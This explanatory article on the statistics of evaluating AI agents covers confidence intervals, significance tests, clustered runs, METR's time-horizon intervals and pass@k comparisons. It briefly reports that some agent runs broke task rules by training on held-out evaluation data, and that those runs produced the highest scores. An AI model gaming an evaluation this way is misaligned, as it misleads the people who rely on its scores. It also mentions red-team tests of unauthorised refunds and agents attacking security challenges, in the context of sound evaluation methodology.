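The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which was consistent with the results in eleven of the twelve conditions. It also assumes that both agents have the same standard deviation and that the evaluators already know it. The smallest numbers in the table are optimistic, since evaluators with only two rounds would have to estimate σ from two scores. The numbers also don't apply to smaller benchmarks. On 12 tasks with a standard deviation of 8.7 points, detecting even a 10-point difference would take about 12 rounds per agent.

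Comparisons on a single task can need even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six combinations of model and scaffold 52 times. The typical standard deviation between runs of one combination was larger than the gap between the best and worst averages. If they had compared two scaffolds on the same model using three runs each, the scaffold with the lower overall average would have scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that detecting the differences they observed between scaffolds would take roughly 39 to 113 runs each.

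### When a single round is enough

A single run is often enough to reveal a large difference. At its recommended temperature, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Its worst round in nano-agent scored 61.8% and its best in R2E-Gym scored 37.0%, so any single round of each would have shown the same winner. The scaffold's design may not explain the whole gap, since nano-agent allowed 500 tool calls per run and R2E-Gym only 100. In the flight-delay experiment, a few runs were not enough to rank the scaffolds, but every run that followed the rules improved on the original program.

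When an evaluation is repeated, the middle of the ranking can change while the top and bottom stay the same. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can make programs faster. Eight agents completed three rounds, and the same agents came first, second and last each time, but some of the others swapped places.

An observed difference can be much larger than the real one, especially on a small benchmark. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks, and one led by 0.054, mostly because of a single task. After three runs of each task, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared.

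A single round gives only a rough upper limit on how much an agent's score varies between runs. If chance affects each task independently, the variance of a round's score is at most s(1 − s)/N, where N is the number of tasks and s is the agent's true average success rate on them, which evaluators can approximate with the observed score. For Devstral-2 on 500 tasks, this limits the standard deviation of the difference between the two scaffolds' scores to about 3 points, far less than the observed gap of nearly 29. With only 12 tasks, the limit would be about 20 points, and a gap of 29 could be due to chance.

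## What can three, five or ten runs establish?

If the receipts agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, its observed success rate is 30%, but an agent with a true rate of 20% or 50% could easily produce the same count. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates compatible with the observed runs. For 3 of 10, the 95% interval is 7% to 65%.

### The binomial model

The usual calculation treats each run like the toss of a biased coin. Every run of the task succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened in the other runs. The chance of exactly k successes in n runs is then

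P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)

An agent with a true success rate of 30% gets exactly three successes in ten runs only 27% of the time. It gets one or none 15% of the time, and five or more another 15% of the time.

The statistical model assumes that the runs are independent, p is fixed and the environment doesn't change. The agent's random choices don't break these assumptions, because p already allows for them, but shared memory does. If the receipts agent keeps notes between runs and reads in run 8 which receipts are duplicates, the ten runs are closer to one long attempt than to ten independent ones.

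A model update halfway through also breaks the assumptions, because the first five runs and the last five then test different agents. Evaluators can look for such drift by repeating an unchanged test, but small shifts are hard to detect. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a customer-service test that researchers repeated after three days. The success rate was the same both times, but the 95% interval for the change went from −7 to +7 percentage points.

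Stopping after the first success inflates the reported success rate. Suppose the true rate is 30% and the evaluators stop as soon as a run succeeds. They will report 1 of 1 in 30% of evaluations, 1 of 2 in another 21%, and so on, for an average reported rate of about 52%. Evaluators who want to stop early need a method designed for it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, describes a sequential test that compares two robot controllers in 10 to 50 trials and saves up to 32% of the trials without more errors.

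### The exact interval

The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, is calculated directly from the binomial formula. Its upper limit is the success rate at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, would occur 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which a result as high as the observed one, or higher, would occur 2.5% of the time. For three successes in ten runs, the 95% interval is about 7% to 65%. An agent with a true rate of 65% would get three or fewer successes about 2.5% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 7% would get three or more about as often.

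If all n runs fail, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, so it is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For three runs, the cube root of 0.025 is 0.29, which gives an upper limit of 71%. These are the intervals for some common results:

| Result | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
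| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |

An agent that succeeds three times out of three may therefore fail most of the time in the long run. With this method, it takes 72 successes in a row to show that an agent is at least 95% reliable. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots, uses ten runs per task and warns that its results for single tasks are uncertain by about 30 percentage points in either direction when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 runs for claims about a single task, which reduces the uncertainty to about 10 points.

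The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. It does not mean that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing that rate.

### Why the usual formula fails at zero

Most textbooks start with a simpler formula based on the normal distribution:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate. For 1 success in 10 runs, the formula gives an interval of −9% to 29%, which includes impossible negative rates. For 0 successes in 10 runs, the term under the root is zero, so the interval is 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that ten failures prove the agent can never succeed.

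This happens often with few runs. If the true rate is 10%, three runs all fail 73% of the time, and the formula then gives an interval that excludes the true rate. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) tested the formula for agents that operate phone apps by simulating runs with success rates based on real results, most of which were close to 0% or 100%. With three runs, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time.

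The formula is still slightly off with larger samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100, the normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended normal intervals for evaluations with many questions. Neither paper supports using them for ten runs of one task.

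The Wilson interval corrects the main fault. The normal formula works out the uncertainty from the observed rate, which is why it finds none at zero. Wilson's method works out the uncertainty separately for each possible true rate, and keeps those rates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. With z = 1.96, the result is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

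A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which states how plausible each success rate was before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, then after s successes and f failures the plausibility follows a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this interval.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian | Exact |
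|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 56% | 1% to 60% | 0% to 71% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. But their simulations average over all possible success rates, and the Wilson interval can be less reliable at a particular rate. If an agent's true success rate is 6%, even one success in three runs puts the lower limit of the 95% Wilson interval just above 6%, so the interval contains the true rate only 83% of the time. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, which can justify the extra width when a mistake would have serious consequences.

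### No successes, or just one

Some evaluators publish a one-sided limit when every run fails. They put the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end, so the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n runs. For larger n this is close to 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 0 successes in 10 runs, the one-sided limit is 26%, compared with 31% for the two-sided one.

Mixing up one-sided and two-sided upper limits can make a smaller test look as good as a larger one. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives a two-sided limit of 13.7% for 0 of 25, and *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives a one-sided limit of 13.9% for 0 of 20. In the R-BED example, evaluators attempt customer refunds above the permitted amount, which a server has to reject. They require an upper limit of at most 10%. None of the 25 attempts gets through, but the claim remains unresolved until a later test with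 0 of 60, which has a limit of 6.0%.

Zero successes in ten runs do not prove that an agent cannot do a task, because an agent with a 1% success rate fails all ten 90% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of such evidence by comparing how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Ten failures are about seven times as probable if the true rate is 15% as if it is 30%, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. But they are only 1.05 times as probable if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. A short test can therefore rule out frequent success but provides almost no information about rare success.

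The result also applies only to the conditions of the test. Kaur points out that an observed rate depends on the procedure and the scoring rule as well as on the model. An agent that fails ten times with a limit of 60 steps might still succeed with 200 steps, another scaffold or better instructions.

One verified success, by contrast, proves that the agent can do the task under the conditions of the test, even if the other nine runs failed. The success rate remains very uncertain, since the exact interval for 1 success in 10 runs goes from 0.3% to 45%. If the grading software mistakenly passes 5% of failed runs, an agent that cannot do the task at all will still have at least one apparent success in ten runs about 40% of the time. Evaluators who want to claim that something is possible should therefore read the record of the successful run and, if they can, reproduce the success.

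### Is 6 of 10 better than 3 of 10?

Suppose the receipts agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs without the notepad and in 6 of 10 with it. The two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested had the same counts on The Last Ones. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a result at least this unlikely would occur if the notepad made no difference.

There are 20 runs with 9 successes between them. If the notepad makes no difference, the 9 successes could have fallen on any of the 20 runs, which is possible in C(20, 9) = 167,960 ways. To get 3 successes without the notepad and 6 with it, one has to pick 3 of the first ten runs and 6 of the second ten:

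C(10, 3) × C(10, 6) = 120 × 210 = 25,200 ways

The other splits work the same way:

| Successes without and with the notepad | Ways |
|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 52,920 |
| 3 and 6 | 25,200 |
| 2 and 7 | 5,400 |
| 1 and 8 | 450 |
| 0 and 9 | 10 |

The test counts the ways to get the observed split or a more lopsided one in the same direction, which gives 31,060. The mirror images, in which the agent without the notepad does better, add another 31,060. The two-sided p-value is 62,120 / 167,960, or about 0.37, so a gap this large would be quite ordinary between two identical agents.

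Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. If one agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the other would have to succeed in 9 of 10 to meet that threshold, since 8 of 10 gives a p-value of 0.07. Ten runs each are therefore likely to miss even large differences. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test would find a significant difference only about 12% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 42 runs per agent, by a standard formula. The same formula gives the figure in *Physical AI* of about 356 trials each to tell 60% from 70%.

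If two agents are run three times each, no difference in success rate can be significant at the 0.05 level under Fisher's exact test. The most extreme result is 3 of 3 against 0 of 3. Three successes can be distributed among six runs in C(6, 3) = 20 ways, and one agent has all three in only two of them, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs each, 4 of 4 against 0 of 4 is significant, with a p-value of 0.03.

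Fisher's test, however, is stricter than it has to be. It treats the total number of successes as fixed, which leaves only a few possible results when there are few runs. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* names this coarseness as the main reason the test finds significant differences too rarely. Barnard's test does not fix the total. If two agents have the same success rate p and each runs three times, the probability that one succeeds every time and the other never does is 2p³(1 − p)³. This is at most about 3.1%, so Barnard's p-value for this result is 0.03. Evaluators should choose one of the tests before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that gives the answer they want.

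A Bayesian comparison uses the same runs to answer a more direct question, how likely it is that one agent has a higher true success rate than the other. If every success rate was equally plausible for each agent beforehand, that probability is about 90% for the agent with 6 of 10, and about 99% for an agent with 3 of 3 against one with 0 of 3. These figures assume that knowing one agent's rate wouldn't help predict the other's. That is unrealistic for two versions of the same agent, and a prior in which their rates are probably similar would favour the apparent winner less strongly.

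### Failing to find a difference does not show equality

A p-value of 0.37 could mean that the two agents are equally good or that there were too few runs to find a difference. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the assumption of no difference, but never for it.

Newcombe's method combines the two Wilson intervals into one interval for the difference between the success rates. For 3 of 10 without the notepad and 6 of 10 with it, the interval runs from −12 to +60 percentage points, so the notepad might slightly lower the agent's success rate or triple it.

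To claim that two agents are practically equal, evaluators need an equivalence test, which *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends. They first choose the largest difference that would not matter in practice, such as 10 points. They can then claim equivalence at the 5% level if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10 points. For two agents that both succeed half the time, this takes at least 136 runs each, even if their scores are identical.

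Few agent studies are that large. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which tests small coding agents, reports such results as "no difference was detected" and states that none of its experiments could show equality. Five runs of a method with a component and five without it are too few to conclude that the component "has no effect."

### Twelve tasks with three runs each

Suppose the evaluators now run an agent three times on each of 12 office tasks. It succeeds all three times on four tasks and fails all three times on the other eight, so it has 12 successes in 36 runs. If they enter 12 of 36 in the Wilson formula, they get an interval from 20% to 50%.

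This interval is too narrow if they want to know how the agent would do on office tasks in general. After the first run of each task, the other two runs added nothing new, so the evidence is closer to 4 successes in 12. Statisticians say that the runs are clustered within tasks. The design effect measures how much the clustering increases the variance of the score:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

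Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the intraclass correlation. In this example, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 3, so the 36 runs are equivalent to 12 independent runs. With a correlation of 0.60, the value for DeepSWE-preview on the coding tasks, the design effect would be 2.2 and the 36 runs would be equivalent to about 16.

The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each task, then calculate the uncertainty from the 12 averages. Miller warns against pooling all the answers because repeated answers to the same question are not independent. Jarmak followed this rule in the five-task comparison of coding agents by using one paired difference per task. The 95% interval for the small remaining lead included zero.

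Another remedy is a hierarchical bootstrap, which builds thousands of artificial data sets from the observed one:

1. Draw 12 tasks at random from the 12, with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each drawn task, draw three runs from its three runs, again with replacement.
3. Calculate the success rate of this artificial data set.
4. Repeat all this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

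For the agent with 12 successes in 36 runs, the choice of method makes a large difference:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Resample only the runs | 33% to 33% |
| Treat all 36 runs as independent | 20% to 50% |
| Resample tasks, then runs | 8% to 58% |

Resampling only the runs gives an interval with zero width, because every task had the same result all three times. Real results can be similarly consistent. In the phone-app results of D'Oro and colleagues, agents always failed in about 68% of the test configurations (an app's data, appearance and starting screen) and always succeeded in about 32%. When the researchers simulated whole benchmarks, intervals from resampling only the runs contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and resampling the tasks too raised it to 95%.

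The bootstrap still gives an interval of 0% to 0% if an agent fails every run of every task, because every artificial data set then contains only failures. It also needs a reasonable number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for clustering fails in small tests, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters worked at every size they tried.

Tasks can also come in clusters. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 maths problems from a benchmark that produces many variants of each problem from a template. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ten templates were also too few for a reliable bootstrap. Even when it resampled whole templates, its intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time.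 Twelve office tasks that all involve the same folder of receipts would have a similar problem.

The choice of what to count as one observation matters just as much when there are no successes or no errors. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* bases its limit of 13.9% on 20 separate components. Counting the components separately under each test regime gives 0 of 54 and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper uses this finer count only descriptively.

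### METR's intervals

The research organisation METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap to estimate time horizons. Its tasks mostly involve software and research, and it usually reports the horizon at a 50% success rate. It assumes that a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and β describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and a model typically attempts each task eight times. To calculate the interval, METR resamples the families, then the tasks within each family, and then the attempts at each task. It refits the curve to each resampled data set and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

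METR first estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the researchers behind the method wrote that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval was wide mainly because the set contained few long tasks, and more attempts at the same tasks would have narrowed it only slightly. METR then enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours.

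A few tasks can still change the result a lot. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but only about 7 hours when it left out the 34 publicly available tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from leaving out five machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well.

These intervals show how much the estimate would change with a different set of similar tasks. They are too wide for judging whether repeating the same tasks would give the same result, and they can be too wide for comparing two models on the same tasks. But they leave out some sources of error, such as mistakes in the estimated human times. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

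## Can the best of several runs be compared with a single run?

Suppose two colleagues test the same agent on a long list of office tasks, and it has a 30% chance of solving each task in every run. Anna runs each task once and reports the share solved. Ben runs each task three times and counts it as solved if any run succeeded. Anna will report about 30% and Ben about 66%. Confidence intervals do not make these scores comparable, because the scores measure different things.

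### What extra tries are worth

If each run succeeds with probability p, at least one of k runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Subtracting p gives the advantage over a single run, which for three tries is

gain = 1 − (1 − p)³ − p = p(1 − p)(2 − p)

The gain is zero if the agent never succeeds (p = 0) or always succeeds (p = 1). It peaks at 38.5 percentage points when p is about 42%.

| Chance per run | Best of three | Gain in points |
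|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 27.1% | 17.1 |
| 30% | 65.7% | 35.7 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 37.5 |
| 70% | 97.3% | 27.3 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 9.9 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gain in a benchmark score from retries is the average of the gains on its tasks, so retries help most when an agent has many tasks that it solves only some of the time. With two tries, the gain on a task is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a single run solves it. This is also the variance of a single run's result on that task.

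Two agents with the same pass@1 can gain different amounts from extra runs. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, ran coding agents three times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With an ordinary command line, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B both had a pass@1 of 56.7%, but Nemotron's pass@3 was 65.4% and GPT-OSS's was 68.8%. GPT-OSS gained more because it was less consistent. It solved 44.8% of the tasks in all three runs, compared with 47.4% for Nemotron.

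The differences can be large enough to change a ranking. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks. The agent has to find and repair weaknesses planted in a real program without breaking anything else. These are four of the results:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 12.1 |
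| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 16.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 64.0% | 18.7 |

GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only 44 tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 92. With four tries each, DeepSeek is slightly ahead, although it is 6.6 points behind on single attempts. Both comparisons are fair because the two agents have the same number of tries in each. Comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro's best of four (64.0%) with GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 (64.2%) would be unfair, because they would look nearly equal even though GPT-6 Astra is 19 points ahead on single attempts.

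### Three tries against one on 30 security challenges

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison. The researchers tested agents on 30 capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must find a weakness in a practice website and retrieve hidden text called the flag. The challenges cover 14 types of weakness, and the researchers had solved every challenge by hand. They limited each run to 50 iterations.

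The researchers built three agents of increasing complexity. In the simplest, a single Executor explores the site and tries to retrieve the flag. The next adds an Evaluator, which can send back a proposed action before the Executor carries it out. The most complex also has a Planner, which first explores the site and writes a plan for the other two. They ran each agent three times per challenge, or 90 times in total.

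For comparison, they used Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. They ran it only once per challenge because they reached their usage limit after about three runs a day.

In the main results, Claude Code and all three engineered agents with the model GPT-5 have the same score, 19 of 30. The researchers conclude that Claude Code's performance is comparable to that of the engineered agents. But for the engineered agents, 19 is the number of challenges solved in at least one of three runs, as the researchers state. A separate table gives the number of successful runs, which makes it possible to compare single tries:

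| System | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs | Success rate per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 45 of 90 | 50% |
| Executor and Evaluator | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 50 of 90 | 56% |
| Planner, Executor and Evaluator | 19 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 53 of 90 | 59% |
| Claude Code | 19 of 30 | (one run only) | 19 of 30 | 63% |

The last column is pass@1. More runs make pass@1 more precise but do not inflate it, so evaluators can compare a pass@1 from three runs with one from a single run.

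With one try each, Claude Code is ahead by 4 to 13 percentage points. The paper's conclusion that a general-purpose agent is a strong baseline therefore holds, and the baseline is stronger than it appears in the headline figures. The paper's claim that all the systems reach the same ceiling of 19 is weaker. Two more runs could not have lowered Claude Code's total and might have raised it. If it had gained as much from extra tries as the engineered agents did, it would have finished with 20 to 23. It might also have gained nothing, because some challenges were out of reach for every system, including three that required a web browser, which none of the agents had.

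The best-of-three score also hides a difference between the three engineered agents. Each solves 19 challenges at least once, but the number solved in every run rises from 12 to 16 as the designs get more complex. Bouchari and colleagues note this and conclude that structure makes their agents more reliable without extending what they can solve.

Claude Code's lead could be due to luck. Its 19 successes out of 30 give a 95% Wilson interval of 46% to 78%, which includes the success rates of all three engineered agents. The order could easily be different on a new set of similar challenges.

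Chance would affect the scores less if the same 30 challenges were repeated. The Executor solved seven challenges in some runs but not others, which suggests that its score varies by about 1.5 challenges from round to round. If Claude Code's score varies as much, its average lead of 1.3 challenges over the Planner agent could easily be due to chance. Its lead of four over the Executor would be more than twice the standard error of the difference, and so harder to attribute to chance. But Claude Code ran only once on each challenge, so its consistency is unknown. If it is much less consistent than the Executor, even a lead of four could easily be due to chance.

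The systems also ran on different models, with GPT-5 in the engineered agents and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in the plain Executor raised the number of challenges solved at least once from 9 to 19. Changing the model can therefore make a far larger difference than any gap between the four systems, so the results cannot show which scaffold is better.

Costs need the same correction as scores, because the Planner agent needed three runs to solve the same 19 challenges as Claude Code. The Planner agent cost $0.59 on average and Claude Code $1.26. If the $0.59 is the cost of one run, as seems likely judging by the step counts, three runs cost $1.77. Stopping after the first success would save only part of the extra cost, because the 11 unsolved challenges would still take three runs each, and failed runs were much longer than successful ones. In a single run,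 the Planner agent costs less than Claude Code but has a slightly lower success rate.

### From 8% to 67% on twelve cases

Probst and colleagues, whose "almost there" mark came up earlier, also score the best of three runs. They tested whether small models that run on a local computer can match larger commercial ones at gaining administrator rights in the twelve test cases.

The researchers added five techniques to an existing scaffold:

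- chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts;
- retrieval, which supplies passages from reference material;
- a structured prompt with a checklist of things to examine;
- history compression, which shortens the record of earlier steps;
- Analyze, a separate step in which the model interprets the latest output before choosing the next command.

They also tested what they call guidance, a one-sentence hint for each case that points to the right part of the system without giving the solution. These are the best-of-three scores for three of the models:

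| Model | Neither | Hints only | Techniques only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 25% | 42% | 75% |

With twelve cases, each case counts for 8.3 percentage points. The rise from 8% to 67% is from one case to eight, and the rise from 8% to 17% with techniques alone is one additional case. A single lucky run can add 8.3 points to a best-of-three score, but only 2.8 points to a success rate over all 36 runs.

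Unlike the security challenges, this comparison uses the same number of tries throughout, except for a human tester and two models whose results come from earlier work. Chance is also unlikely to explain the main result. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for one case against eight, and two small models improved by the same amount. But the improvement came from combining the hints and the techniques, since neither alone helped the small models much.

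GPT-4o with hints but without the techniques also solved eight cases. The researchers say that the small models match it, which is true of the best-of-three scores. Whether they succeed as often per run is another question. The marks in the researchers' ablation study, which tests different combinations of the techniques on Llama3.1 8B with hints, show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Techniques switched on | Solved at least once | Best of three | Successful runs | Success rate per run |
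|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 2 of 12 | 17% | 5 of 36 | 14% |
| Chain of thought | 5 of 12 | 42% | 8 of 36 | 22% |
| History compression | 6 of 12 | 50% | 9 of 36 | 25% |
| Analyze | 6 of 12 | 50% | 15 of 36 | 42% |
| All except chain of thought | 5 of 12 | 42% | 14 of 36 | 39% |
| Analyze, chain of thought, retrieval | 8 of 12 | 67% | about 17 of 36 | 47% |

History compression and Analyze have the same best-of-three score, but Analyze succeeded in 15 runs and history compression in only nine. History compression also has a higher best-of-three score than the combination of four techniques, although the combination succeeded in 14 runs. History compression solved four of its six cases only once in three runs, while the combination solved four of its five every time, so someone who can make only one attempt would do better with the combination.

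This recalculation is possible only because Probst and colleagues published how many of the three runs solved each case. They claim no statistical significance. They write that more than three runs were not feasible and that, with a benchmark of this size, their claims concern mechanisms, not leaderboard rankings.

### Picking the best of 24 configurations

The best-of-three rule counts only the best run of each case. Naming the best configuration adds a second selection. Five techniques that can each be on or off give 32 combinations, but only 24 are distinct because retrieval works only through the Analyze step. Probst and colleagues name Analyze with chain of thought and retrieval as the best of these, with eight cases solved.

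To see how much luck such a choice can involve, imagine 24 configurations that are equally good. Each one always solves four of the twelve cases and never solves another four. On each of the remaining four, it has an even chance of at least one success in three runs. On average, a configuration solves six cases, or 50%. The chance that it solves all four of the uncertain cases is 1 in 16. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 24 does so is

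1 − (15/16)^24 ≈ 79%

Researchers who reported the best configuration would therefore usually report 67%, although every configuration has a true average of 50%.

The real configurations are not equally good, since two of them solved only two cases. But the ranking at the top could easily change. The combination named as best solved eight cases, the full set of five techniques also solved eight, and nine other combinations solved seven. The combination named as best solved three of its eight cases in only one run out of three, and one of those three in round 39 of 40. Without retrieval, the same combination solved seven cases, with about as many successful runs.

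Averages over many configurations suffer less from this problem than a single winner's score. Eight pairs of configurations without retrieval differ only in whether Analyze is on. Analyze raised the number of solved cases in all eight pairs, from an average of 4.5 to 6.6. This supports the researchers' main finding that Analyze is the most useful technique, at least for the one model used in the study. Another eight pairs, all with Analyze, differ only in retrieval. Adding retrieval raised the score in four pairs, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in one, for an average gain of a quarter of a case. There is therefore little reason to think that retrieval made the winner good.

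Statisticians call the inflation in a selected winner's score the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how large it is on public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far the new winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled this excess down to estimate what it would be on a benchmark of the full size.

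On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks and had 173 entries, two entries shared first place at 79.2%. The estimated inflation of that top score was 0.9 points. That is small, but seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

Among closely matched entries, the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. All else being equal, a correction of 0.9 points on 500 tasks would grow to nearly 6 points on 12. This estimate is only a rough guide to the privilege-escalation study, which compared 24 configurations of one model rather than 173 separate entries.

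*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured how much selecting high-scoring candidates inflates the reported improvement. Over 19 rounds, a program generated new candidates, scored them on a fixed set of questions and kept the ones that did well. The paper compared the reported improvement with the improvement on 300 questions not used for selection. The reported improvement was too high by an average of 10.8 points when the selection set had 16 questions, 6.1 points with 64 and 1.8 points with 256.

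The remedy is to test the winning configuration again. New runs on the same twelve cases would remove the lucky runs from its score. New cases would also show whether it just happened to suit the old ones. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues checked their own correction this way, ranking the models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half.

### Giving the baseline the same number of tries

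Unequal numbers of tries are easy to overlook when a method makes several attempts internally. *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026) tested an agent that rewrites the mathematical description of a problem so that a solver program can handle it faster. The agent improved 102.8 problem instances on average, while a single request to the same language model improved 64. However, the agent checks about five candidates per run, and keeping the best valid answer from five independent requests improved 101 instances. Making more requests and checking the answers can therefore produce nearly all of the agent's gain over a single request.

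The same problem arises when evaluators combine two different agents. Magnuson and colleagues compared a coding agent that uses the command line with one that uses a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it. After one run of each, the debugger agent had solved some tasks that the command-line agent missed. This suggested that the two complement each other, but a second run of the command-line agent would also solve some tasks that its first run missed.

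The fair comparison is between two runs of one agent and one run of each. If the agents' chances of success on a task are p and q, one run of each succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The researchers estimated this from three runs per agent and averaged it over the 500 tasks:

| Two runs | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Command line twice | 62.7% | 64.7% |
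| Command line once, debugger once | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| Debugger twice | 55.9% | 47.8% |

For both models, running the command-line agent twice was better than combining it with the debugger agent. Most of the apparent specialisation was variation between runs.

### When the best of several runs is the right figure

The best of k runs is a suitable measure for anyone who can retry easily and recognise a success, as an attacker often can. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that a captured flag is proof of success, whereas a repair that blocks one known attack may leave others open. The best-of-three scores in both security studies are therefore a reasonable measure of what somebody with three attempts could achieve, but the evaluators need to give the baseline three attempts as well.

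More attempts can also produce better work. In the flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The starting program scored 0.715. Keeping the best of three attempts improved the typical result by 0.008 over a single attempt, with a 95% interval of 0.006 to 0.010. The researchers chose the best attempt on one set of flights and scored it on another, so the winner's curse does not inflate this gain.

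They also had to reject runs that broke the rules before picking the best run. Only ten of 312 runs broke them, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, but those ten included the seven highest scores. Keeping the highest score would have meant picking a rule-breaking run whenever one of those seven was among the attempts.

Extra attempts are much less useful without a reliable way to check the answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct try maths problems many times. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But the study also tested two common ways of choosing an answer without knowing the solution, a majority vote and a second model that scores the answers. Both stopped improving at around 100 attempts.

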